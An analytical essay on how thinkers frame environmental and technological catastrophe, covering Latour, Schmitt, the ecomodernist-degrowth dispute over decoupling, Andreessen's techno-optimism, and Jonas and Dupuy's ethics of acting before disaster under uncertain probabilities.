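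Latour also draws on the historian of science Stephen Toulmin's account of the wars of religion. After a fanatic murdered the tolerant French king Henry IV in 1610, Europeans lost patience with doubt and looked for certainty in the state, in science or eventually in the market. The religious trappings disappeared, but people still believed that they had already arrived. When Latour says that modern people live after the apocalypse, he means they think the great break with the past is behind them and went well. A campaigner who tells them to change their whole way of life sounds absurd to them, because they believe they already did so when they became modern.

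Latour thinks the same history explains why supposedly materialist societies neglect matter. People who expect the Earth to be paradise are bound to be disappointed, and they come to despise it. He also writes that the West fell on other civilisations like an apocalypse, bringing them a real end of the world. He begins the lecture with a study that links a dip in carbon dioxide around 1610 to the death of some fifty million Native Americans, whose fields went back to forest.

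When critics accuse ecologists of apocalyptic talk, Latour wants the ecologists to ask them whether they place themselves before, during or after the apocalypse. He is interested only in those who answer "during", because they know that time is passing and that what they do in it matters. He insists that nothing entitles anyone to predict the end of the world. For him, speaking as though the end were near is an exercise, with "totally artificial" steps, that draws attention back to the present. He takes from the philosopher Günther Anders the idea of a prophet who predicts disaster in order to be proved wrong.

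Latour does not keep to this exercise consistently. In London he told the story of Albrecht Dürer, who prepared his soul for the end of the world in 1500 while investing in prints of the Apocalypse that he hoped to sell at a profit. Latour admitted that false alarms are old but said that this time the prophecy might succeed, which is a vague forecast. In the first lecture of the book, he says that the decisive war over the climate has already taken place, and that people probably lost it without noticing they were in it. So he too places a catastrophe in the past, but the moderns' apocalypse ended well and leaves them nothing to fear, whereas his is a loss that people still have to live with.

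The lecture's explanation of inaction is ingenious but thinly supported. Latour gives one example that nearly fits, an Illinois congressman who told a committee that God had promised Noah there would be no more floods. The congressman did think the worst was over, but his confidence came from Genesis, not from a belief in progress. The response to ozone depletion also counts against the thesis. In 1987, within about fifteen years of the first scientific warning, the same modern governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If a medieval heresy had made them insensitive to the material world, it should have stopped them then too. The simpler explanation is that substitutes for those chemicals were available and the companies that made them could accept the change, while the whole economy runs on fossil fuels. Latour's account works better as a description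 of the mood in which comfortable people say that something will turn up.

### A war without a referee

The seventh lecture turns to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Latour compares him to a poison that a laboratory keeps in case it needs a strong active ingredient. He takes from Schmitt the distinction between friend and enemy. An enemy in this sense is someone with whom a conflict could become deadly, and no agreed rule or neutral judge could settle it. He need not be wicked, or even a rival in business. In Schmitt's account, politics begins when there is no such judge, and a conflict that has one is only a matter for police work.

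According to Latour, people used to treat Nature as the judge of their disputes. Those who thought nature proved them right saw their opponents as slow learners rather than real enemies, and expected them to agree once somebody explained the facts. The climate dispute ended this expectation, because governments did not change course even when the facts were as well established as facts can be. Latour concludes that there was never a judge and that the parties should admit they are at war, since only parties who admit it can negotiate a peace.

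Latour also takes a history of land from Schmitt. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt argued that European states limited their wars with one another for two centuries by seizing territory overseas. Latour adds that coal and oil were another new world, this one underground, which states took with just as few scruples. Now there is no empty land left to ease their rivalry. Schmitt always imagined people taking the land, but Latour describes the land taking hold of the people.

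Latour calls those who accept this the Earthbound and opposes them to the Humans, who still think they can leave every place behind. He says that the Humans live in the Holocene and the Earthbound in the Anthropocene, and that they "would have to agree to go to war". He thinks each side should state who it is, what it depends on, which territory it will defend and whom it is willing to sacrifice. A territory here is everything a group needs to survive, not an area on a map, so a French farm may have part of its territory in a Brazilian soya field.

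Latour defends borrowing from Schmitt, a Nazi, by saying that he rejects Schmitt's cult of the leader who decides above the law, and that openly declared enmity is safer than the hidden kind. Schmitt thought wars become limitless when one side treats the other as criminals to be punished, and Latour sees the destruction of the living world as such a war, waged by people who thought they were only tidying up. This defence has some force against campaigners who present their own preferences as facts about nature. But the limited wars that Schmitt admired were between states that recognised each other and could sign a treaty. The Humans and the Earthbound have no governments that could surrender or sign one, and Latour himself says that the front line runs through each person's soul. Without such limits, the distinction between friend and enemy mostly adds hostility, which others can use for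 purposes he would have hated. Latour could argue without Schmitt that climate policy involves real conflicts of interest which no expert can remove, and this is the valuable part of his argument.

The peace talks Latour imagined were far gentler. In *Inside the 'Planetary Boundaries'*, the last of the Edinburgh lectures, he had proposed looking to works of art for new collective rituals. In May 2015 he and the French climate negotiator Laurence Tubiana brought about two hundred students to a theatre in Nanterre, outside Paris, to rehearse that December's climate conference. Among the 41 delegations, Forest came on stage after France and Oceans after the Maldives, each with the same standing as a state. The students negotiated over how each delegation occupied its territory and whom this harmed, rather than over shares of carbon dioxide, and they did so without appealing to a world government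 or to the laws of nature or economics.

Latour thought the simulation more realistic than the actual conference because it gave seats to interests that national borders divide. He was partly right, since a country represents both its fishing fleet and its coast, and no one represents the fish. But the students had no voters or industries to answer to, so they could easily be generous, and the Oceans delegation was still a few people deciding what the oceans need. The real conference produced an agreement that almost every state joined. Giving forests seats would make some harms harder to ignore, but the participants would still have to decide who pays.

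### *Laudato si'*

Latour was revising the book in 2015 when Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the care of "our common home". It was unexpected help for Latour, who writes that he had nearly given up hope of making his lecture on religion understandable. He was pleased that the Pope addressed the Earth as sister and mother, and even more pleased that Francis tied ecology to politics without belittling the sciences. Latour calls the encyclical a new version of the *Communist Manifesto*.

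The encyclical was also relevant to an old dispute about Christianity's part in the ecological crisis. In 1967 the historian Lynn White blamed Christianity for giving man mastery over nature. Latour thinks the damage came later, when Christians lost a contest with science over whose knowledge was certain and turned away from the cosmos to concentrate on saving souls. He reverses a saying of Jesus, asking what use it is to save your soul if you lose the world. To Latour, Francis seemed to be calling the church to care about the Earth again.

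Latour takes what suits him from Pope Francis's encyclical. For Francis, the Earth is a mother because God made it, and God gives it its order. Latour's Gaia "mistrusts all transcendence" and has as many designs as it has inhabitants. He openly wants an alliance rather than a doctrine, and ends by hoping for an assembly of all the gods. The alliance makes political sense, since a pope reaches people who will never read a sociologist. But it also suggests that believers can come to care for the Earth without first accepting that they live in the end time.

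### The elites who left the common world

*Down to Earth* gives another explanation of why so little happened, in which the people at the top fully understood the problem. Latour hypothesizes that from about the 1980s a large part of the ruling classes concluded that the planet did not have room for both them and everyone else. They stopped pretending to share a future with the rest, which would explain deregulation, exploding inequality and climate change denial, three developments that people usually discuss separately. He compares them to first-class passengers on the *Titanic* who know the ship will sink, reserve the lifeboats and ask the orchestra to keep playing.

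In Latour's account, politics had long moved between the Local, which people were leaving, and the Global, which modernisation promised to everyone. That promise has failed, and many voters have turned back towards a nation that can no longer protect them. Trump offered a direction that Latour calls Out-of-This-World, in which a country behaves as if it did not depend on the Earth. For Latour, this direction became official when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris agreement in 2017. His alternative is the Terrestrial, an attachment to a particular place and to everything that place depends on, wherever it is.

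Latour conceded that his hypothesis looked like a conspiracy theory. His best evidence is ExxonMobil, whose scientists had published sound work on climate change before the company put its money into more extraction and into promoting public doubt. That shows a firm protecting its product from a danger it understood, but not that a class decided to abandon everyone else. Deregulation and rising inequality began before most politicians had given the climate much thought, and they have other well-documented causes, among them tax cuts and the decline of trade unions. The hypothesis is more plausible for recent years, when some of the very rich have bought shelters in remote places.

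The account of elites in *Down to Earth* is also hard to reconcile with the lecture on the end of time, where people fail to act because they feel safe. The elites feel far from safe. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different people, with the frightened rich reassuring a public that is inclined to believe them, but Latour never worked out who belongs in which group.

*Down to Earth* nevertheless partly answers Wark's criticism that *Facing Gaia* hides capitalism behind the history of ideas. Latour had written that, for Westerners, "nature", meaning their idea of it, had made the world uninhabitable. Wark asked why he did not blame the mode of production, colonial extraction or the ruling class, and complained that he gave agency to everything except labour. Wark also found it in poor taste to enlist indigenous peoples in a European reaction against modernity. The criticism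 about capitalism is fair. Oil companies appear in the lectures mainly as sponsors of denial, and hardly ever as employers or businesses whose profits depend on extraction.

In his defence, Latour had said since 2011 that the rich were the culprits, and he treated "humanity" as a dangerous fiction that hides who did what. After *Down to Earth* he also moved closer to Wark's questions. In March 2020, during the first lockdown, he circulated a questionnaire that asked people which suspended activities they hoped would not resume, and how the workers in them could find other work. In 2022 he and the sociologist Nikolaj Schultz published a book that called for an "ecological class". But he wanted this class to form around what people need to keep the Earth habitable, more than around their place in production. This leaves out much of the difference between, for example, a coal miner and a mine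 owner, who both depend on a stable climate even though only the owner can close the mine.

In *After Lockdown*, Latour presents his long-running argument about limits through an experience most of his readers had just had. He borrows the travelling salesman in Kafka's story who wakes up as an insect, and suggests that people shut indoors had learned what it is like to live inside something, as termites live inside the mound they build. Nobody will leave the thin layer of air, water and soil that living things have made. He distinguishes the world people live in, which their laws and borders describe, from the world they live from, which supplies their food and fuel, and he wants them to bring the two together.

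Others had the same hope. *The apocalypse of Gaïa* (2020), a French article on Latour's work, asks whether the pandemic had at last made people sensitive to the constant warnings. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent that year but had returned to roughly their previous level by the end of 2021.

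## The ecomodernist dispute over catastrophe and technology

The quick return of emissions after the lockdowns would not have surprised the ecomodernists, who expect people to choose growth over climate policy whenever the two conflict and think the world's poor are right to do so. The Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), written by eighteen of them, sets out a plan to end that conflict. The eighteen included Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, who founded the institute, a Californian think tank. The others included Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the environmental scientist Erle Ellis, the writer Mark Lynas and the physicist David Keith, best known for his geoengineering research.

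Kallis and Bliss, in *Post-environmentalism*, trace these ideas to the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-2000s, where they grew out of frustration with American environmentalism. In a 2004 essay, *The Death of Environmentalism*, Nordhaus and Shellenberger argued that the green movement could not cope with global warming because it offered narrow technical policies, such as fuel standards for cars, instead of appealing to values that most voters already held.

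### Cities, farms and reactors

The ecomodernists hope for a "good Anthropocene", in which people live better, the climate is stable and wild nature has more room. They keep the old environmental aim of shrinking human impact but reject the aim of living in harmony with nature, because living that way takes up too much space. They think nature does best where people do not depend on it, since people who cook with firewood degrade forests, and people who live on wild game can hunt a species out of a region.

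Their plan starts with cheap energy. Electricity and modern fuels replace wood and dung, power tractors, and make it possible to produce fertiliser and desalinate water. Farmers can then grow more food per hectare with fewer workers. The people who leave the land move to cities, which hold nearly four billion people on 1 to 3 per cent of the Earth's surface. City dwellers also have fewer children. Unneeded farmland can return to forest, as it did in New England, where tree cover rose from about half of the land in the late nineteenth century to about 80 per cent. The manifesto adds that the land needed to feed an average person halved in the fifty years from the mid-1960s.

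The energy must itself use little land, so the ecomodernists favoured nuclear power, though they thought reactors would have to become safer and cheaper to spread widely. They doubted that most renewables could power the world. Solar was an exception, but they said it still needed substantial innovation and cheap storage. Ten years later, in the first half of 2025, solar and wind were growing faster than world electricity demand, according to the energy think tank Ember, while nuclear power's share had slipped to about 9 per cent. The ecomodernists were right to expect a large contribution from cleaner technology, but they were wrong to favour nuclear power.

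The weakest step in the ecomodernist argument is from higher yields to spared land. A farmer who earns more from each hectare has a reason to clear more land. The sociologist Thomas Rudel and colleagues looked at ten major crops between 1970 and 2005 and found that countries seldom raised yields and reduced farmland at the same time. Those that did tended to import more grain or to have programmes that took land out of farming. The ecomodernists partly anticipated this, writing that wild nature would also need a political movement to defend it. But they wrote far more about reactors than about how such a movement could succeed.

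### Relative and absolute decoupling

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services, emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each unit, and then doubles its output. If firms cut emissions to 0.7 tonnes a unit, the total rises from 100 to 140 tonnes. This is relative decoupling, because emissions grew more slowly than the economy. If firms cut emissions to 0.4 tonnes a unit, the total falls to 80 tonnes, which is absolute decoupling. The planet would still go on warming, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air until emissions are close to zero. To cut the original total by 90 per cent while output doubled, firms would have to get down to 0.05 tonnes a unit.

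Caradonna, Borowy and colleagues replied to the manifesto in 2015 on behalf of degrowth, a movement that wants richer countries to reduce production and consumption in a planned and fair way. They called decoupling a myth and wrote that, over the past century, emissions had fallen only when economies shrank, usually during a war, a recession or a political crisis.

That is no longer tenable. The Breakthrough Institute later counted 32 countries whose economies had grown while their emissions fell, even counting the emissions from making the goods they import. The Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that publishes a yearly account of emissions, found in 2025 that 35 countries had cut their fossil emissions over the previous decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before that.

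The same scientists expected the world's fossil emissions to rise by 1.1 per cent in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. Most of the national declines are also slow. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel, two researchers sympathetic to degrowth, calculated in 2023 that, at their 2013 to 2019 pace, eleven rich countries that had achieved absolute decoupling would need on average more than 220 years to cut their emissions by 95 per cent. This is not a forecast, because countries can speed up, but the existing examples are far from what the climate requires.

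The record on materials is worse. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of metals, minerals, fuels and crops in 1970 and about 106 billion in 2024. The world economy grew roughly fivefold in that time, so the decoupling was only relative. The ecomodernists predicted that humanity's total impact could peak and decline this century. Some rich countries have shown that this is possible for carbon, but global material extraction has not begun to fall.

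The degrowth critics also cited a claim that natural gas production had peaked around 2010, but it has since grown by more than a quarter. They accused the ecomodernists of suggesting that the whole world was gaining forest, although the manifesto's claim covered only "many parts of the world".

Giorgos Kallis, an environmental scientist in Barcelona, made a better argument in *An Ecomodernist Mishmash*, where he wrote that societies should limit growth because people would prefer a simpler life with more direct ties to one another and to other living things. This argument rests on a preference rather than on planetary limits, so statistics about decoupling can't refute it. But its supporters have to persuade a majority to share that preference, and no government has yet won office by promising lower consumption.

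### Latour and the monster

For several years the ecomodernists thought of Bruno Latour as an ally. He had written a long, favourable review of a book that Nordhaus and Shellenberger published in 2007, and in 2010 he was a senior fellow of their Breakthrough Institute. By his own account, they excerpted the review and titled the excerpt "Love Your Monsters". The institute named a 2011 collection after the piece and put the piece online in 2012.

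In *Love Your Monsters*, Latour (2012) argues that Dr Frankenstein's real sin was abandoning his creature, although people usually read *Frankenstein* as a warning against making such creatures at all. The creature turns to crime only after its maker has fled from it in horror. Latour thinks modern societies treat their technologies in the same way. They expect technology to free them from nature, and when it produces something like global warming, they are appalled and vow to leave nature alone. He wants them to expect unintended consequences and look after what they have made. His example of such care is the French national parks, which have villages, well-kept roads and "highly subsidized cows".

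Latour interprets the precautionary principle along the same lines, as acting without waiting for certainty and then following the action through to its consequences. In the 1980s, French officials waited for experts to agree before acting on blood contaminated with HIV, and hundreds of patients received it in the meantime. He thinks that both the principle's opponents and many environmentalists misread it as a rule against doing anything new.

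The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton answered in *Love Your Scapegoats* by retelling Frankenstein with the chemistry professor as the true creator. The professor is delighted with the monster and, rather than running away, has more of them made and uses them to gain power. Hamilton argues that the danger comes from whoever controls a technology, so environmentalists should worry more about Exxon than about oil. He also asks what care can achieve once an unintended consequence has killed people or wiped out a species.

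This second objection is more serious for Latour's parable. Looking after a technology works when its makers can still reach and correct it, as they can with a park or a blood bank. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years, even if the people who emitted it care about the consequences. The parable is good advice for technologies that people can still correct, but it does not help them decide whether to release something they could never take back.

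The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* presented Latour's essay as advice to raise technologies like children, with implications for GM crops and the future of green politics. This was accurate but incomplete, because Latour had also written that the task required more than embracing innovation, and that people were becoming ever more attached to the rest of nature. The manifesto's central word was "decoupling", the opposite of attachment. When a co-author cited Latour in the manifesto's defence, Kallis replied that it was an example of the modernism Latour had spent his career criticising.

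### The speech at Sausalito

Latour came to the same conclusion. In June 2015 the institute invited him to its annual meeting in Sausalito to discuss the manifesto. In *Fifty Shades of Green*, Latour (2015) confessed to "a deep antipathy" to ecomodernism. He compared it to telling chain smokers that electronic cigarettes would save them, and that they could go on exactly as before with a high-tech product and a doctor's approval.

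Latour's comparison with electronic cigarettes helps his opponents. Trials have found that smokers who switch to electronic cigarettes are more likely to give up tobacco than those who use patches or gum, and the vapour contains far fewer poisons than smoke. Many who switch remain dependent on nicotine, which bothered Latour. An ecomodernist could accept the comparison and say that a less harmful habit is a large improvement for someone who isn't going to quit.

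Latour's more serious charge was that *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* was written "as if humans were still alone on stage", deciding how much land and money to allot to a passive nature. He compared the Anthropocene to *Life of Pi*, in which a boy has to share a lifeboat with a tiger, because humans, he said, now have to live with an Earth that reacts quickly and unpredictably. In one paragraph the manifesto warns that climate change, ozone loss and ocean acidification could have catastrophic effects, but the charge is fair to most of the rest. The plan relies on high yields from a small area of farmland, for example, without considering what heat and drought might do to those yields.

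Latour also defended catastrophism. On the first evening he had heard a guest say it was time to get away from "that doomsday mood". He answered that the Earth itself had become the source of the drama, so catastrophe was no longer something poets and playwrights imposed on a calm world. He suspected that people objected to apocalyptic talk because they believed the end of time was already behind them.

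As in his lectures on Gaia, Latour wanted politics to begin with a list of friends and enemies, and he found none in the manifesto. The Breakthrough Institute's *What is Modern in Ecomodernism?* records the replies. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet said that the ecomodernists did have a theory of politics, which began with a forum for criticism, and that a new movement did not need to name its enemies at the outset. Latour liked the idea of bringing people together to disagree, but asked what they would do with the disagreement. The philosopher Steve Fuller accepted that modernity was a myth and defended it as a story that motivates people and helps them judge whether they are doing well.

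Latour distanced himself from the institute after this. In 2024 the institute published a partial concession, *Two Modernities, Two Ecomodernisms*, which argues that decoupling suits farming but not the forests of the American West. People put out every fire there for decades, and the climate is now warming, so these forests would burn worse if people withdrew. The essay concludes that ecomodernism needs Latour's attachment as well as decoupling.

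### A faith in progress

Hamilton, who also spoke at Sausalito, accused the ecomodernists of practising theology without knowing it. A theodicy is an argument that a good God can allow evil because it serves some larger good. In *The Theodicy of the “Good Anthropocene”*, Hamilton (2015) argues that the ecomodernists have kept this argument but replaced God with human progress, so that environmental damage becomes a stage on the way to a better world. In his view, this amounts to telling the victims of droughts and floods that their pain is justified.

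The charge fits some ecomodernist writing. In 2011 Ellis called the new epoch "an amazing opportunity" and predicted that people would be proud of the planet they made. It fits the manifesto less well, because the manifesto states that technological progress is not inevitable and that the state has to support it. At the meeting, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *A Good Anthropocene?*, Lynas told Hamilton that he was expressing a hope and did not think anything was "predestined or designed". Fuller instead defended providence, saying that people who believe their hardships will lead somewhere are more likely to persevere.

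Hamilton's scientific objection is stronger. Ellis had argued that humans have transformed ecosystems for thousands of years and that the Earth supports more people as a result. Hamilton replied that all this evidence comes from the Holocene, when the climate was unusually steady. A forest's regrowth after logging is poor evidence of how ice sheets and oceans will behave in conditions in which no one has ever farmed. He weakened the point by adding that the Earth would very likely be hotter by 2100 than at any time in 15 million years. Current policies point to warming of a little under 3°C, which is usually compared to a period about three million years ago. His argument still holds with that figure, because that period was also long before our species existed.

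Hamilton and Lynas disagreed most sharply about who was blocking action on climate change. Hamilton complained that the manifesto did not mention Exxon, the Koch brothers or the fossil fuel lobby. Lynas blamed climate denial partly on the left, for insisting on anticapitalist solutions alone. After fifteen years of following the climate negotiations, he said the hardest question was how poor countries would develop. He thought a coal plant in Bangladesh could be good if it replaced wood fires, whose smoke kills people indoors. Hamilton conceded that greens had been wrong about GM crops and had exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power, but he thought it absurd to blame them more than the oil companies. Both had a case, since Germany closed working reactors while it was still burning coal, and oil companies spent decades funding doubt about the science.

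In these exchanges, ecomodernists accept that catastrophe could happen but treat it as a problem that better technology can solve. They distrust doom as a political message because they think it frightens voters without winning them over, and because those who preach it usually go on to demand limits. Relying on technology works well for problems that leave time for several attempts, but it offers much less if the technology arrives late. The manifesto's only fallback is the hope that modern energy might one day be used to remove carbon from the air. Caradonna and colleagues feared that its authors would turn to geoengineering, which Stengers also rejected. The manifesto does not mention geoengineering, although Keith's signature made the fear understandable.

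### Artificial intelligence and techno-optimism

Artificial intelligence has had a much smaller place in ecomodernist writing. The Breakthrough Institute's *Ecomodernism*, an index of its work, lists data centres under energy and has no heading for AI. The institute's writers came closer to discussing AI risk in December 2022, when they argued about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. In the institute's *On the Differences Between Ecomodernism and Effective Altruism*, deputy director Alex Trembath agreed with many effective altruists about growth and nuclear energy but objected to what he called their "unworkable longtermism".

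Johannes Ackva, who had moved from the institute to effective altruism's work on climate, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Effective Altruism Isn’t Unworkably Longtermist or Anti-Institutionalist* that longtermism is only one part of the movement. Even people who reject longtermism have reason to prevent an AI system from killing billions of people within a few decades, if one could do so, because they can care about people now alive. Ecomodernists can take this kind of danger seriously. In *Six Minutes to Winter* (2025), Lynas warned that nuclear war could destroy civilisation.

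*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, is the best-known attack on the idea of AI risk by an admirer of growth. Its author, Marc Andreessen, is an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He is not part of the ecomodernist movement, though he shares its enthusiasm for nuclear power and its view that richer societies can treat nature better. He also describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, which he thinks has been waged under names that include existential risk, sustainability, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and degrowth. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented if it had not been blocked are "a form of murder".

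Andreessen counts the people AI might save but not those it might kill, although the dispute is about how the two compare. His list of enemies is also odd because it treats existential risk and degrowth as parts of the same campaign. Bostrom, who did most to define existential risk, is a transhumanist and is unlikely to have campaigned with degrowth researchers.

Andreessen's manifesto differs from *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* on the role of the state, though readers could easily take him for an ecomodernist. He trusts markets and wants governments not to interfere. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* refuses to equate modernisation with corporate power or laissez-faire, and it calls for public research, subsidies and "regulations to mitigate environmental hazards". Someone who accepts such regulations for a nuclear reactor could accept safety rules for an AI system without giving up any ecomodernist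 belief.

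## Jonas and Dupuy on acting before a catastrophe without a probability

Andreessen and the people he attacks disagree about how many lives AI would save or take, and neither side has past cases on which to base an estimate. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people may have to act against a catastrophe even when no one can say how likely it is. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy accepted this duty but doubted that people would act on it, because they do not really believe that the worst can happen. He proposed that they think of the catastrophe as fixed in their future, so that they would prevent it.

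### The bad prognosis

Jonas wrote that older moral rules dealt mostly with people who lived at the same time and near one another. Modern technology can affect people centuries from now, so those who use it have a duty to find out what it will do. But the technologies with the largest effects are often the hardest to predict, and nobody can have a duty to make a prediction that is impossible.

Jonas argued that when humanity itself is at stake, and people cannot tell which of two credible forecasts is right, one of ruin and one of success, they should act on the forecast of ruin. His first reason was that evolution moves in small steps and can absorb many mistakes, whereas a large technological project may leave no chance to correct one. Technologies also gather momentum, so people are freer to choose at the start than later. Finally, he held that people may gamble with what is their own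 but have no right to stake everyone's existence. He accepted that a statesman might risk a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to make it greater.

Jonas also thought that people learn what they value by imagining its loss, an idea he called the heuristics of fear. People don't spontaneously fear harm to strangers in the distant future, so he thought they had a duty to imagine it and let it frighten them. This fear helps people decide what to protect, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

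The rule depends on what counts as a credible forecast, since anyone can imagine almost anything leading to ruin. It also has a political drawback. Jonas himself wondered whether a well-meaning and well-informed autocracy might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy, which comes close to the self-appointed saviour Stengers warned about.

### Noah in mourning

Günther Anders, who had studied with Jonas at Marburg, wrote a story about the problem of warning people. Dupuy retells it in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, from a book Anders published in 1972. Noah, tired of announcing a flood that never comes, puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only for someone mourning a child or a wife. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah tells them that they have, and when they ask when, he answers, "Tomorrow." He is mourning them today because nobody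 will be left to mourn them after the flood. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false."

Noah persuades the carpenter without giving odds, by making the deaths feel as if they have already happened. The ark will not stop the rain, but if they finish it in time, some people will survive and Noah's prediction that nobody would will be wrong. Jonas defended such prophets against people who mock them when the disaster doesn't happen: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." This defence is fair when people heeded the warning, but it also protects bad prophets, because a false alarm and a successful warning both end with no disaster. Telling them apart requires finding out what would have happened if nobody had acted.

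The story leads Dupuy to an unusual view of what people owe the future. He doubts that anyone can care personally about generations who do not yet exist, and he bases the duty on the present instead. He argues that if humanity ended, everything people had done would lose its meaning. Existential-risk researchers more often base the duty on the value of the future lives themselves. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, criticises these researchers for believing they are almost alone in their concerns, although Anders and Hannah Arendt wrote about closely related questions in the decades after the Second World War.

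### Knowing without believing

*How to Think About Catastrophe* (Dupuy, 2022), first published in French in 2002, sets out what Dupuy calls enlightened doomsaying. He begins by rejecting the precautionary principle. Stengers objected to its word "proportionate" because officials weigh a seller's losses when deciding what is proportionate, while Dupuy argues that nobody can proportion a measure to a harm of unknown size.

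He also thinks the principle mistakes the kind of uncertainty involved. It refers to the current state of knowledge, which implies that more research would remove the uncertainty. But an ecosystem may absorb damage for centuries and then, without warning, cross a threshold and change abruptly. Small accidents early in a technology's development can set its direction, and nobody can predict future discoveries. Research sometimes leaves a decision-maker less certain, because it uncovers unsuspected complications.

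Dupuy also objects that probabilities leave out what philosophers call moral luck. Someone who bets on black when two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black has bet sensibly, even if a white ball comes out. But people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely, though both took the same risk. Dupuy thinks later generations will judge today's technological choices by how they turn out. Perhaps they will, but many philosophers think the two drivers are equally to blame, and a judgement made only afterwards can't help someone deciding now.

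Dupuy's main objection is that uncertainty is mostly an excuse, and that people fail to act because they do not believe what they know. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that he was astonished at how easily it became real. Dupuy also cites the English researcher David Fleming, who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. This finding fits the contrast between ozone depletion, where substitutes were available, and climate change. It also suggests that working on solutions would be a simpler remedy than a new philosophy of time.

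### A future taken as fixed

Dupuy thinks the danger of a catastrophe is too easy to dismiss when people picture time as a tree whose branches are possible futures, as most do. On this view, someone who warns of a catastrophe describes a branch that people can still avoid, and if they avoid it, it was never the real future. Dupuy instead suggests "projected time", in which people treat the future as fixed and reason back from it to the present.

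People can't treat just any future as fixed, because what they expect affects what they do. A forecaster has to find a future that people will bring about once they hear it forecast. Dupuy borrows a term from mathematics and calls such a future a fixed point. His model is French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners consulted widely and published a picture of growth attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to act on. If firms expected growth and invested accordingly, the forecast came true.

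If people believe a forecast of catastrophe and act on it, the catastrophe doesn't happen and the forecast turns out to be false. If they expect this, they may stop believing the forecast and stop acting. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the city repents, God spares it, and Jonah looks like a false prophet. Dupuy devotes part of his book to this story, according to the review *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’* (2025).

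Dupuy proposes announcing a catastrophe that people will prevent, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a very small weight, ε. This keeps the catastrophe in the future, so people still have something to fear and go on preventing it. If ε were exactly zero, they would stop. The clearest case is nuclear deterrence, to which Dupuy later devoted a book, since each side is careful partly because a war could start by mistake.

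*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) gives the example of the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not. This is a sensible attitude for someone who must never relax, even though the two statements seem to contradict each other. Sixteen months later, bombers killed 52 people on the city's trains and a bus.

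### Two policies and an unknown probability

Suppose a government must decide whether to let firms go ahead with a new technology. A catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of whatever the government values, and specialists' estimates of its probability range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Stopping the firms would sacrifice benefits worth 30 units. Assume at first that it would also remove the danger completely.

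| How the government decides | Loss if it goes ahead | Loss if it holds back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, probability 0.1% | 1 | 30 | Go ahead |
| Expected value, probability 10% | 100 | 30 | Hold back |
| Expected value, every percentage in the range equally likely | 50.5 | 30 | Hold back |
| Expected value, 0.1–1% as likely as 1–10% | 21.5 | 30 | Go ahead |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 30 | Hold back |

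The expected loss is 1,000 units multiplied by the probability, so the government should hold back if the probability is above 3 per cent. The specialists' range includes values above and below that figure. The government could average over its own degrees of belief, but the result depends on how it spreads them. An even spread over the percentages gives an average of about 5 per cent, which favours holding back, while an even spread over orders of magnitude, where each tenfold step counts the same, gives about 2.15 per cent, which favours going ahead. The specialists gave no reason to prefer either spread. If the government also counted the value of all future generations, the loss could easily exceed 30,000 units, and it should then hold back even at 0.1 per cent.

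Under worst-case choice, which decision theorists call maximin, the government compares only the worst outcome of each policy. It holds back because a loss of 30 units is smaller than a loss of 1,000. It would do the same if holding back meant losing 999 units and the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, which is hard to defend.

The example shows how Dupuy's proposal works, although he did not design it for choosing between two policies. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the government lets firms go ahead and 0.01 per cent if it stops them, because somebody might break the ban. The government imposes the ban whenever the forecast is above 3 per cent. If a forecaster announces 5 per cent, the government imposes the ban and the probability falls to 0.01 per cent. If the forecaster announces 0.01 per cent, the government lets firms go ahead and the probability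 rises to 5 per cent. No single forecast can be accurate once the government has heard it and acted on it.

With Dupuy's method, the government would treat the remaining accident as a real event in its future instead of a number small enough to ignore. It would hold back even after the danger had fallen, and so make the forecast of 0.01 per cent come true. This is why Dupuy and Grinbaum insist that the weight of the catastrophe is not an objective probability. If people responded to it as they do to ordinary probabilities, they would relax. Dupuy's 2005 lecture is less clear, since it calls ε a probability and compares it to those of quantum mechanics, which makes the idea more mysterious without supporting it.

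The forecaster could also say that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the government goes ahead and 0.01 per cent if it holds back. Both statements are true whatever the government does, so the paradox disappears. Dupuy regards this as ordinary prevention and thinks people don't believe such warnings strongly enough to act. His case therefore depends on a psychological claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled many experiments and found that frightening messages change behaviour, and more so when they also tell people what they can do. That supports Jonas's view that fear is useful, but gives no reason to present a catastrophe as certain.

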